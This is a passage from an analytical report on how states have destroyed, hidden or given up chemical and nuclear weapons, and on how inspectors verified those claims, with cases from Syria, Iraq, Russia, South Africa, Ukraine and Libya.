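The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, and both countries missed that deadline too. In December 2011, when it was clear that they would, the members voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let them continue with extra reporting and no penalty.

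These delays were less suspicious than those over smallpox because the chemical stocks shrank almost every year and inspectors measured by how much. Other governments could tell that the United States and Russia were slow but still intended to destroy their stocks.

### Factories and suspicions

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, for its checks on civilian industry. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and other substances with few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which can be made into mustard gas in one step but is also used in inks and dyes. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

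Companies report the chemicals they make or use above certain amounts. In a normal year the OPCW carries out about 240 industrial inspections, and around 5,000 plants are open to inspection. Inspectors would therefore visit the average plant about once every 20 years, though they visit riskier plants more often. That is enough to make companies keep careful records, but a government that wanted to make nerve agent would be very unlikely to use a plant that is open to inspection.

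The treaty allows challenge inspections of sites that are not on any list. Inspectors can set out within a day of a request. The Executive Council can stop them only if three-quarters of its members agree, within 12 hours, that the request is frivolous or abusive. The accused government must let the team into the disputed area within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. The government may cover equipment or limit access to particular rooms to protect unrelated secrets, but it must then try to answer the suspicion in some other way.

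No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. The accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and four and a half days is long enough to move a small stock. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused government could cite the result as evidence of its compliance, and it might demand an inspection in return. The longer states go without making a request, the more hostile an act the first one becomes. Governments have preferred to question each other or ask the OPCW for technical help.

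### The American stock

In 1985, more than a decade before the treaty came into force, Congress told the Army to destroy most of its chemical weapons by September 1994. The old weapons were obsolete and some were leaking. The Reagan administration wanted to replace them with new shells that would mix two less dangerous chemicals in flight, so the United States was not yet giving up the capability. It began to do that in 1990, when it agreed with the Soviet Union to stop production. A year later President George H. W. Bush promised to destroy the whole stock once the treaty was in force.

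Officials first expected the destruction to cost less than $2 billion. It cost about $40 billion, and the last weapon was destroyed 29 years after the original deadline.

Most of the delay came from disputes over how to destroy the weapons. Congress barred moving them across state lines, so the Army had to build a plant at each of eight depots, in addition to one on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. Every plant needed environmental permits, and many nearby residents opposed incinerating nerve agent. In Kentucky, a campaign led by Craig Williams, a Vietnam veteran, helped persuade Congress in 1996 to withhold money for incinerators there and in Colorado until the Defense Department had studied other methods.

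By January 2012 the Army had destroyed about 90% of the stock. The rest was in Kentucky and Colorado, where engineers were still building plants to break the agent down chemically. The Colorado plant started operating in 2015 and the Kentucky one in 2019.

Williams and his neighbours wanted the weapons gone as much as anyone, and by then the Army had no use for them. That is probably the main reason the programme survived 38 years of overruns under seven presidents. If an influential group of officers had still wanted nerve gas, they would have had many chances to stop the programme through the same permits and lawsuits.

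Some old chemical weapons remain outside the declared stockpiles. American workers still dig them up at former test ranges and dumps, and Japan is still recovering shells that its army abandoned in China in 1945. The treaty has separate rules for such finds.

### Russia and Novichok

Russia started destroying its chemical weapons in December 2002 and finished on 27 September 2017, with substantial foreign help. The United States alone spent about $1 billion on a destruction plant at Shchuchye. The OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared.

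Less than six months later, on 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed in Salisbury, England, along with his daughter Yulia. Someone had smeared a nerve agent on his front door handle. The Skripals survived, as did a police officer who was poisoned at the house. That summer a man living nearby found a perfume bottle containing the same agent and gave it to his partner, Dawn Sturgess, who died.

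The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents Soviet chemists developed from the 1970s. Russia had never declared any. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the programme, revealed the programme's existence in 1992. Russia prosecuted him for disclosing state secrets, then dropped the case. When he published chemical structures in a book in 2008, Western governments still preferred not to discuss the programme. In a 2009 cable, later leaked, the United States told its diplomats to avoid the subject, presumably for fear of spreading the recipe.

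Britain asked the OPCW for technical help. Its inspectors collected their own samples and sent them to independent laboratories, which confirmed Britain's identification of the poison and found it very pure. Britain had not asked the OPCW to name the country that made the poison, and the OPCW did not do so. Russian officials denied involvement, said their country had never had a programme called Novichok, and suggested several other possible sources, including Britain. British prosecutors charged three men they identified as Russian military intelligence officers. In December 2025 a public inquiry led by Lord Hughes, a retired judge, concluded that Putin must have authorized the attack.

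In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. Doctors in Omsk said they had found no poison, but after his transfer to Berlin a German military laboratory identified a Novichok. French and Swedish laboratories reached the same conclusion. Samples that OPCW staff took from him in Berlin contained a chemical of the same family. Russia again denied responsibility and complained that Germany was withholding evidence. In October 2021, 45 countries used a treaty procedure that gave Russia ten days to answer their questions, and Russia responded largely by asking its own.

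The chemical findings in both cases are very firm, because several laboratories in different countries reached the same result. The case against the Russian state is also strong, though it depends on other evidence, such as travel records, phone data and the choice of victims. But neither poisoning shows that Russia kept a stock it could use in war. An assassin needs a few grams at most, and a capable laboratory could have made the poison after 2017 using know-how that no inspector could remove.

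The treaty's reporting rules do not cover such small amounts. A laboratory may make up to 100 grams a year of Schedule 1 chemicals for research or medicine without declaring it. Making them for protection against chemical weapons does require a declaration, but no Novichoks were on the schedules until June 2020. Before then, the treaty banned them only through its general rule against using any toxic chemical as a weapon. Its members, including Russia, had agreed in November 2019 to add two groups of Novichoks. The chemical found in Navalny's blood in August 2020 was related to the newly listed ones but was not itself listed.

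### Syria's declaration

In August 2013, rockets carrying sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks. A joint OPCW-United Nations mission worked in the country from October 2013 until September 2014 (Trapp, 2015, *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*).

Syria's civil war made it impossible to build a destruction plant there, so ships took the most dangerous chemicals abroad. An American crew neutralized about 600 tonnes of them aboard a converted cargo ship, the *Cape Ray*, in the Mediterranean. Inspectors eventually verified the destruction of all 1,300 tonnes that Syria had declared and of its 27 declared production plants. No country had ever removed a chemical arsenal during a civil war, and the sarin ingredients that were shipped out could not be used in later attacks.

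On 4 April 2017 a Syrian aircraft dropped a sarin bomb on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. Investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations blamed the Syrian government. The OPCW had kept samples from Syria's declared stock in 2014, and impurities in the sarin matched them, so the attackers had probably used an ingredient that Syria had held back. Russia rejected the finding and vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate.

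Syrian forces also dropped cylinders of chlorine, including on Douma in 2018. Removing stocks could not have prevented that, because chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical that water companies need.

The inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration since 2014. Their samples contained traces of nerve agents that the declaration did not explain, and the government kept changing its account. In November 2020, al-bab's *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020) counted 86 monthly OPCW progress reports and more than 20 meetings with Syrian officials, but many of the questions were still open. Syria then stopped the talks by refusing a visa to one inspector. According to the United Nations, the next round took place in autumn 2023, after a gap of more than two and a half years.

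In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the sites behind three chemical attacks in March 2017, declare its remaining weapons, and settle the open questions. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation, the first time they had done this to a member state. The suspension had no visible effect on the Syrian government, which was fighting for survival with Russian support.

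### What inspectors found after Assad

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. The most detailed account is OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), dated 24 May. Assad's government had declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons. By then the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved, and its teams had visited more than 20 sites since March 2025. Inspectors had resolved seven of the 26 problems with the original declaration.

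Inspectors on these visits sampled decaying, buried barrels and found two chemical warfare agents. They also found that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. In March, the war between Iran and the United States and Israel forced the inspectors to leave Syria for several weeks.

Then, in early May, a team in the coastal and central regions found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Flatoff (2026) reported in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that some of the rockets were of the type used in the sarin attack on Ghouta. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the discovery confirmed what his staff had been saying since 2014, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

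The United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026) describes how Syria's new government followed the treaty's procedure. In June the government amended its declaration to add a production plant, an ingredient of nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. In July the Executive Council approved arrangements for the storage sites and a plan for verifying the destruction, and restored Syria's rights. In August inspectors confirmed that the stored weapons matched the new declaration and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs.

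The bombs were empty, which makes them much less dangerous than filled ones. They belong to the treaty's Category 3, which covers unfilled munitions and equipment. But an air force has no reason to hide empty chemical bombs unless it hopes to fill them. An American diplomat told the Security Council that the bombs were similar to the one used at Khan Shaykhun.

The work was still going on in late November. Sabrina Dallafior, who had succeeded Arias, told the treaty's members that earlier that month a team had found what looked like equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) reported that a Syrian minister had announced the destruction of a first chemical "missile". Both articles come from Syria's state news agency. The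 missile may well have been one of the rockets from May, since Arabic uses the same word for "missile" and "rocket".

By October Syria had also given the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the old programme (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*). Syria had 18 suspects in custody and was preparing a first trial (Reuters, 2026, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*). Documents and former staff may lead inspectors to more sites than random visits would.

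If the OPCW had closed the Syrian case in 2020, as Russia wanted, it would have certified a declaration that left out at least a production plant, a nerve-agent ingredient and dozens of munitions. Russia's representative told the Security Council in September that the OPCW had "artificially" dragged out the case for more than ten years and could have settled it much earlier. Some of the inspectors' questions may have been pedantic.

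Syria's account of its chemical weapons may never be complete, even with a willing government. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's envoy to the OPCW, told Flatoff that he did not expect a declaration that was "100-percent accurate". Israel made a full account harder by bombing Syrian chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, to keep the contents from armed groups. The strikes may have destroyed some weapons, but they also destroyed evidence of how many there had been.

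### Iraq's missing proof

Iraq had created the same difficulty for itself in 1991. The ceasefire after the Gulf War required it to hand over its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles for destruction under UN supervision. Iraq declared part of what it had, and that summer officials secretly destroyed much of the rest on the orders of Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, so that inspectors would not learn how large the programmes had been.

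Iraq's plan to destroy weapons secretly failed within a year. In March 1992, after inspectors had found inconsistencies, Iraq admitted that it had destroyed missiles and chemical munitions without their supervision. Until July 1995, it still denied that it had ever made biological weapons. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan the next month, and the government, afraid of what he would say, led inspectors to crates of documents on his chicken farm.

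UN inspectors supervised the destruction of about 690 tonnes of Iraqi chemical agent between 1992 and 1994, along with thousands of tonnes of ingredients. Nobody has seriously disputed this supervised destruction since, but what Iraq destroyed without inspectors remained in dispute for 12 years.

Inspectors wanted production logs, orders to destroy weapons, lists of what went into each pit, and the names of witnesses. Iraq had few such records for 1991 and said it had destroyed others. It claimed, for example, to have poured away its last 1.5 tonnes of VX, a very potent nerve agent. Inspectors could test the soil and show that someone had dumped VX there, but not how much.

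The records that did turn up sometimes added to the uncertainty. In July 1998 an inspector at the Iraqi air force headquarters found a document listing the chemical bombs used in the war with Iran, and Iraqi officials took it from her. Iraq finally handed it over in late 2002. It recorded 13,000 bombs dropped between 1983 and 1988, but Iraq had told inspectors that it used 19,500. The 6,500 bombs left unaccounted for could have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent.

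Hans Blix, who led the UN's inspectors for chemical and biological weapons, presented this gap to the Security Council in January 2003. The following month he told the Council that one "must not jump to the conclusion" that the missing weapons existed, though he could not rule it out. Iraqi workers were already digging up fragments of bombs at an old dump to prove that Iraq had destroyed the bombs. The American and British governments treated the gaps as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded Iraq in March.

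The Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American team of more than 1,000 people, then searched the country and questioned its former officials. In 2004, under Charles Duelfer, the group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no credible signs that Iraq had produced chemical weapons after that. It also concluded that Saddam had wanted to recover the capability once sanctions ended and had been reluctant to look defenceless to Iran.

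Fear of Saddam inside the government had also distorted the record. Former officials told the group that staff had dumped anthrax near one of his palaces in 1991 and had never admitted it to the UN, because they were afraid of how he would react if he found out.

Iraq had not destroyed quite all of its chemical weapons. American troops found about 5,000 old chemical shells, rockets and bombs between 2004 and 2011, and some soldiers were injured by them. The weapons were corroded and dated from before 1991, and many had been lost or forgotten. They were not the active arsenal the invading governments had described.

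Iraq gained no trust and little relief from sanctions by destroying the weapons in secret. It could have proved their destruction by inviting inspectors to watch. Better records might not have prevented the war, since some American officials wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found, but they would have made the case for war much weaker.

### Why gaps are hard to read

In both Iraq and Syria, inspectors took the amount the country had produced, subtracted what it had used and what it had verifiably destroyed, and asked about the remainder. This method works well for a declared stock in a guarded bunker, where all the figures are small enough to check, but badly for the history of a whole programme. A 1% error in Russia's production records for 40,000 tonnes would be 400 tonnes, almost a third of everything Syria declared. The method therefore could not show whether a state had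 kept an amount small enough to fit in a perfume bottle.

Neither Syria's nor Iraq's figures added up, but Syria was hiding weapons and Iraq had almost none left. Before the two governments fell, an inspector reading only the accounts would have had good reason to suspect both.

The treaty has an excellent record with declared weapons. It removed stocks large enough to fight a war with, and even the most suspicious governments accept that those weapons no longer exist. In Syria, the most inspectors could do about undeclared weapons was refuse, for ten years, to call the declaration complete. They could find the bombs only after a government that wanted them found took power.

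## When have states given up nuclear weapons, or stopped building them?

Every nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are difficult and expensive to make, so the plants that produce them usually keep detailed records. These records give inspectors a better chance of reconstructing the history of a nuclear programme than of a chemical one. They have done this most thoroughly in South Africa, the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them.

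### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa's programme began in 1971, when the minister of mines allowed scientists to study nuclear explosives for civil engineering, an idea the United States was also exploring. The work later became a weapons programme, but accounts differ on when. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) dates the change to 1974. Stumpf (1995), a senior nuclear official who chaired the committee that dismantled the bombs, dates it to about 1977. An American intelligence report quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* gives the date as 1973.

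The date matters because Stumpf partly blames the United States, which stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor in 1976. He argues that this pushed the government towards building a bomb and lost the United States what little influence it had. If the IAEA's date is right, the government had chosen a weapons programme two years before the fuel cutoff.

South African leaders had other reasons to feel threatened. Portugal had withdrawn from Angola and Mozambique in 1975, Cuban troops had arrived in Angola, and other countries were restricting arms sales to South Africa because of apartheid. In April 1978 the government approved a strategy with three phases. At first, the government would neither confirm nor deny having nuclear weapons. If an enemy threatened South African territory, it would privately tell the United States or another power about them. If that brought no help,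 it would announce the weapons or test one underground. Stumpf says the government never went beyond the first phase.

South Africa's bombs used the simplest design, a gun that fires one piece of uranium into another. The first, finished in November 1979, was for demonstration only. South Africa built five more that aircraft could carry between 1982 and 1989, and had also made the uranium core for a seventh. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that each had a yield of 10 to 18 kilotons, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb. According to Stumpf, the whole programme cost about $200 million, which a medium-sized industrial country could afford.

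F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and ordered a study of how to dismantle the weapons. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, neighbouring Namibia was about to become independent, and the Soviet Union was losing interest in southern Africa. The bombs no longer had an obvious purpose, and they kept South Africa out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it would need to join to trade normally in nuclear technology. Earlier governments had seen little point in joining while apartheid kept the country isolated anyway.

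Many outsiders suspected that de Klerk also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress (ANC). The Center for Public Integrity's *South Africa rebuffs repeated U.S. demands that it relinquish its nuclear explosives* links his decision to the expected end of white rule. He approved dismantlement in principle in November 1989, three months before he freed Nelson Mandela, but by then he may well have expected to negotiate with the ANC. He could have had both motives, and it is hard to say how much each one mattered.

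### Secret dismantlement

President de Klerk confirmed in writing on 26 February 1990 the order to dismantle South Africa's nuclear weapons. Workers began taking the bombs apart that July. They melted down the uranium cores and returned the metal to the Atomic Energy Corporation, which received the last of it during the night of 5 September 1991. South Africa had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and it signed its inspection agreement with the IAEA ten days after the last delivery.

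When inspectors arrived in November, nobody told them that the uranium had come from bombs. Stumpf argues that South Africa had no duty to tell them, because the treaty applies only from the day a country joins. He is probably right about the law, but the inspectors lacked the most important fact about the uranium while they were trying to establish whether the country's declaration was complete. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* points out that their first report, in September 1992, did not mention any signs of a weapons programme.

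De Klerk's officials finished destroying the bomb programme's documents on 23 March 1993. The next day, he told Parliament about the bombs and invited the IAEA to see everything.

The inspectors could therefore check the uranium much better than the bombs. They compared identification numbers on surviving parts with the logbooks kept when the weapons were built, and the numbers matched. But nobody had recorded how the demonstration bomb was taken apart. Robert Kelley, who took part in the inspections, writes that the agency was not able at the time to verify the development and destruction of actual weapons. His first lesson from this work, in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), is not to destroy evidence before someone can analyse it thoroughly.

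Blueprints that help an inspector would also help a bomb-maker. The inspectors themselves recommended destroying the remaining drawings and parts that could reveal the design, and keeping the archive records for only three more months.

### Accounting for the uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a small amount of product with a much higher share of uranium-235 and a large amount of waste, called tails, with a lower share. All the uranium-235 that enters the plant must end up in the product or the tails, or be lost along the way, so inspectors can try to check whether the amounts add up.

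Suppose an invented plant has no losses and declares these figures:

| Material | Total uranium | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium fed in | 200,000 kg | 0.7% | 1,400 kg |
| Weapons-grade product | 556 kg | 90% | 500 kg |
| Tails | 199,444 kg | 0.451% | 900 kg |

The account balances exactly, since 500 and 900 make 1,400. But if inspectors can measure the uranium-235 in the tails only to within 5%, the true amount could be as low as 855 kg. The other 45 kg might then be in product that the state has hidden.

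That is nearly enough for one of South Africa's bombs. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) gives 385 kg of uranium for the seven cores, or 55 kg each, of which about 48 kg was uranium-235. More efficient designs need less. The IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its benchmark for one weapon, and in the hypothetical plant an error of less than 3% in the tails could hide that amount.

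The real plant, at Pelindaba near Pretoria, was harder to check. Its tails were in more than 270 cylinders and contained far more uranium-235 than the enriched product did. Because tails are worth very little, nobody had mixed the contents evenly or analysed them accurately. In 1992 the inspectors reported that the uranium-235 account did not balance.

They then worked out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. They went through thousands of operating records to see when it had been running and how much uranium had been lost in reactions with the plant's own materials. In August 1979, for example, a reaction between the uranium gas and the hydrogen that carried it stopped the plant for eight months, and it didn't produce highly enriched uranium again for almost two years. Anyone hiding a bomb's worth of production would have had to fit the extra running time into these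 records without creating a contradiction.

By September 1993 most of the discrepancy had disappeared. The IAEA said it was "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have produced about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared. An audit also showed that the uranium supplied for the weapons had been returned.

South Africa declared in 1991 that the plant had produced about 921 kg of highly enriched uranium, but Albright's later total is 993 kg. The difference seems to have come mostly from scrap, filters and corrected measurements. The extra material weighed more than a bomb core, but at an average enrichment of 42% it contained only about 30 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors then spent years measuring small amounts in thousands of waste drums. In its statement for 2010, the IAEA first included South Africa among the countries where it saw no sign of undeclared nuclear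 activity.

Iraq secretly destroyed weapons in the same summer that South Africa was melting down its last cores, but could not prove it before the 2003 invasion. Inspectors accepted South Africa's account within two years, largely because the uranium and the plant's operating records still existed. South Africa also let them visit "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", including sites not on its own list.

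### The uranium South Africa kept

South Africa gave up its bombs but kept the uranium. According to the Center for Public Integrity, about 220 kg of the former bomb fuel was still in a vault at Pelindaba in 2015. That would be enough for about four bombs of the old design. Albright estimated that at the end of 2014 the country had 220 to 250 kg of unused uranium enriched to 80% or 90%, and 700 to 750 kg of highly enriched uranium in all, much of it in spent reactor fuel and leftovers from making medical isotopes.

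American officials worry mainly that the uranium could be stolen. In November 2007 two armed groups broke into Pelindaba, and one reached the emergency control centre and shot an employee. South Africa calls the break-in an ordinary burglary. In 2011 President Barack Obama wrote to President Jacob Zuma offering to help turn the uranium into safer reactor fuel, and Zuma refused. Two years later Obama offered $5 million worth of fresh fuel in exchange for the uranium in old fuel elements, but Zuma never accepted.

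South Africa's weapons-grade uranium fuelled its research reactor and helped it earn about $85 million a year from isotopes. But the reactor switched to low-enriched fuel in 2009, and at about the same time the country began making isotopes without weapons-grade material. Officials then said that someone might discover other uses for the uranium later. They also objected to giving it up while the United States kept thousands of warheads. "People who smoke can't tell someone else not to smoke," said Abdul Samad Minty, for many years the country's leading nuclear diplomat.

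South Africa's energy minister, Gwede Mantashe, confirmed in 2024 that the country still had highly enriched uranium and had declared it to the IAEA, but said the enrichment level was classified (Bloomberg, *South Africa Still Owns Highly Enriched Uranium, Netwerk24 Says*, 2024). Kelvin Kemm, a former chairman of the state nuclear company, said in 2026 that the weapons-grade stock was still there (Mokwena, *South Africans Terrified of Weapons-Grade Enriched Uranium in a Secret Location*). The headline's "secret location" is misleading, because IAEA inspectors know where the material is.

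Keeping the uranium does not violate the treaty, which bans nuclear weapons but allows enriched uranium at any level for peaceful use under inspection. But making the uranium was the hardest part of building the bombs, so South Africa has a considerable latent capability, which may soon grow. World Nuclear News' *Joint venture to produce HALEU in South Africa* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the state nuclear company agreed with a private partner to build a plant at Pelindaba for reactor fuel with higher enrichment than usual. Such fuel contains less than 20% uranium-235, well below weapons grade, but enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach 90%.

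### The weapons the Soviet Union left behind

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads in Ukraine, 1,400 in Kazakhstan and 81 in Belarus. On paper, Ukraine had the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. The former republics also had thousands of short-range weapons, which Russia had removed by May 1992.

The three new states did not fully control these weapons. The missiles stood on their territory, and in Ukraine many of the officers guarding them swore loyalty to the new country. But commanders in Moscow kept the launch codes.

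In May 1992 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Belarus and Kazakhstan did so fairly quickly. Ukraine's parliament wanted compensation and protection first, and in January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send its warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel and American help with the cost of dismantling missiles.

On 5 December 1994 in Budapest, the United States, Britain and Russia signed separate memorandums with Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. They promised to respect each country's independence and existing borders, not to use force or economic pressure against it, and to consult if anyone questioned these commitments. They also promised to go to the UN Security Council if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against any of these countries, but they did not promise to defend them. American negotiators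 had insisted on "assurances" in the English text because "guarantees" might suggest a duty to send troops, though the Ukrainian text uses the word for guarantees.

The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995, and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996. Kelley notes that none of the three countries had systematic international verification. The Soviet Union had also left about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium in poorly guarded storage in Kazakhstan, and the United States secretly flew it out in 1994.

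Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. Ukraine asked for the consultations promised in the Budapest Memorandum, and Russia did not attend. Russian officials argued that a coup had changed the government in Kyiv and that Russia had never promised to keep unwilling regions inside Ukraine. The argument is weak because the memorandum has no exception for changes of government. After Russia's full invasion in February 2022, many Ukrainians concluded that giving up the weapons had been a disastrous mistake. Bill Clinton, who had signed for the United States, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about persuading Ukraine to agree.

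The political scientist John Mearsheimer warned in 1993 that Russia might one day try to retake Ukraine and that only nuclear weapons would reliably deter it. His forecast looks very good now, but his remedy is more doubtful because Ukraine could not have used the weapons when it gave them up. It would have had to replace the Russian launch controls. The Soviet Union had built the long-range missiles to hit the United States, and they were poorly suited to nearby targets in Russia. Ukraine also had no plant for making or refurbishing warheads, which need regular maintenance and replacement parts.

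None of these obstacles was permanent. Ukrainian factories had built some of the Soviet Union's largest missiles, and the bombers also carried nuclear cruise missiles. Some experts thought Ukraine could have taken control of part of the arsenal within a year or two. But Russia might have attacked first, and the United States would probably have withheld aid while Ukraine's economy was collapsing. Ukraine gave up a chance to become a nuclear power, but pursuing it would have carried high risk and cost. It might have bargained for a stronger promise, though in 1994 no Western government was offering to defend it.

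Belarus has since moved the other way. In 2022 it removed from its constitution the commitment to be free of nuclear weapons, and both Belarus and Russia have repeatedly said that Russian nuclear weapons are now in Belarus, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

### Libya

In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It had secretly bought enrichment equipment and drawings for a bomb from the smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Western intelligence agencies knew about the equipment, but according to Kelley the drawings surprised them.

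Libya was a long way from a bomb. Kelley calls the programme "failing" and says Gaddafi gave it up after watching the invasion of Iraq. The invasion probably influenced him, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Libya approached British intelligence just before the invasion began, and in 1999 Libyan officials had offered to discuss their chemical weapons with the United States. Gaddafi also badly wanted an end to sanctions. In October 2003, American and British officials had a ship bound for Libya searched and found centrifuge parts on board, which made further denial difficult.

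American aircraft and ships carried away Libya's nuclear equipment within months. South Africa could keep weapons-grade uranium under inspection, but Libya had to give up even a cylinder of uranium gas. IAEA rules would have allowed both countries to keep such material, so Kelley attributes the difference to how much other governments trusted each one.

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent. It had destroyed roughly half by February 2011, when equipment at the destruction plant broke down and an uprising began. NATO aircraft intervened the next month, and rebels killed Gaddafi in October. The new government then told the OPCW about several hundred artillery shells and a few bombs filled with mustard. Gaddafi's government had deliberately left these out of its declaration, although it did give up its nuclear programme. As in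 Syria, inspectors learned of them only after the government fell. Workers destroyed the munitions by early 2014.

Within days of the first NATO air strikes in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the deal with Libya had been a trick to disarm the country before attacking it. North Korean officials have repeated the point ever since, though they have an obvious interest in doing so. Gaddafi's fall cannot explain why North Korea built a nuclear weapon, because it first tested one in 2006. Libya might also have had no bomb by 2011 even if it had kept its programme, and its remaining mustard agent did not deter NATO. Still, Gaddafi gave up a weapons programme in return for better relations with governments that helped overthrow him eight years later, and any leader considering a similar offer will know that.

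### Programmes that ended before a bomb

Most countries that have considered building nuclear weapons have not built any. In an essay in Verfassungsblog, Maas puts the number of programmes "undertaken or considered" at about 31 to 38 and says that governments abandoned most of them.

The share of countries that gave up depends heavily on what counts as a programme. Philipp Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) finds that 31 countries at least explored the possibility, 17 launched a weapons programme and 10 acquired weapons. About two-thirds of those that explored it (21 of 31) stopped short of a bomb, compared with only about two-fifths of those that launched a programme (7 of 17). Counting early studies makes giving up look more common, because it is much easier to end a feasibility study than to close a plant that is already making plutonium.

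Not every case in these numbers reflects a voluntary decision. Air strikes and wars stopped the programmes in Iraq and Syria, and governments still disagree about what Iran intends. Counts also differ on whether to include Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which Bleek leaves out of his ten.

Sweden began nuclear weapons research in 1945, and in 1954 its supreme commander publicly asked for nuclear weapons. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and from the late 1950s they allowed research only into protection against nuclear attack. A good deal of this research would also have helped to design a bomb. By the mid-1960s Sweden could probably have built one within a few years. But military leaders had begun to see that the bomb would take money from aircraft and tanks, many Swedes opposed it, and the country expected some American help in a war with the Soviet Union. Sweden signed the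 Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

The United States made Taiwan stop its nuclear weapons programme twice. Taiwan started the programme in secret after China's first nuclear test in 1964, using a research reactor from Canada. The United States, which supplied Taiwan's conventional weapons and the fuel for its nuclear power stations, forced it to halt the work in the late 1970s. Scientists resumed some of it in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, who had been passing secrets to the CIA, fled to the United States. American officials then made Taiwan shut the reactor down.

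Ariel Levite, in *Never Say Never Again* (2003), finds that American pressure and reassurance often helped persuade states to give up nuclear weapons or stop building them, but seldom worked alone. He also argues that many governments never make a final decision and instead hedge, keeping enough technology to build a bomb later. Rupal Mehta, in *Delaying Doomsday* (2020), is more confident about outside pressure and finds that states are most likely to stop when the United States combines rewards with a credible threat of force.

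Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) focuses on domestic politics. She argues that leaders who depend on foreign trade and investment avoid nuclear weapons because a weapons programme would endanger both, while leaders of closed economies have less to lose. Maria Rost Rublee, in *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), gives more weight to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that it changed the bomb from a normal ambition for a modern state into something that respectable governments did without.

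Taiwan best fits the explanations of Levite and Mehta, although the United States relied more on Taiwan's dependence on it than on any threat to attack. Taiwan also fits Solingen's explanation, because its economy depended on exports. Sweden fits Rublee's explanation better, but money and the expectation of American help mattered there too. South Africa stopped when it was trying to return to the world economy, as Solingen would predict, but its security had also improved. With so few countries and so many causes at once, nobody can separate the effects with much confidence.

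### The large arsenals

South Africa's six bombs were the largest arsenal any state has built for itself and then given up. Ukraine and Kazakhstan gave up far more warheads, but they had inherited them and could not launch them.

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and an estimated 12,187 in January 2026, according to SIPRI. Russia and the United States made most of the cuts but still hold about 83% of the warheads in military stockpiles. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. North Korea may have about 60.

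The American Baruch Plan of 1946, a proposal for international control of nuclear technology, failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to one analysis reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). The later Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its five recognized nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but it sets no deadline. In May 2026, its members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row.

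New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads but did not require either to destroy the warheads it removed from missiles. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, though in September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year. Both countries could now put stored warheads back on existing missiles, and SIPRI expects both to deploy more in the coming years.

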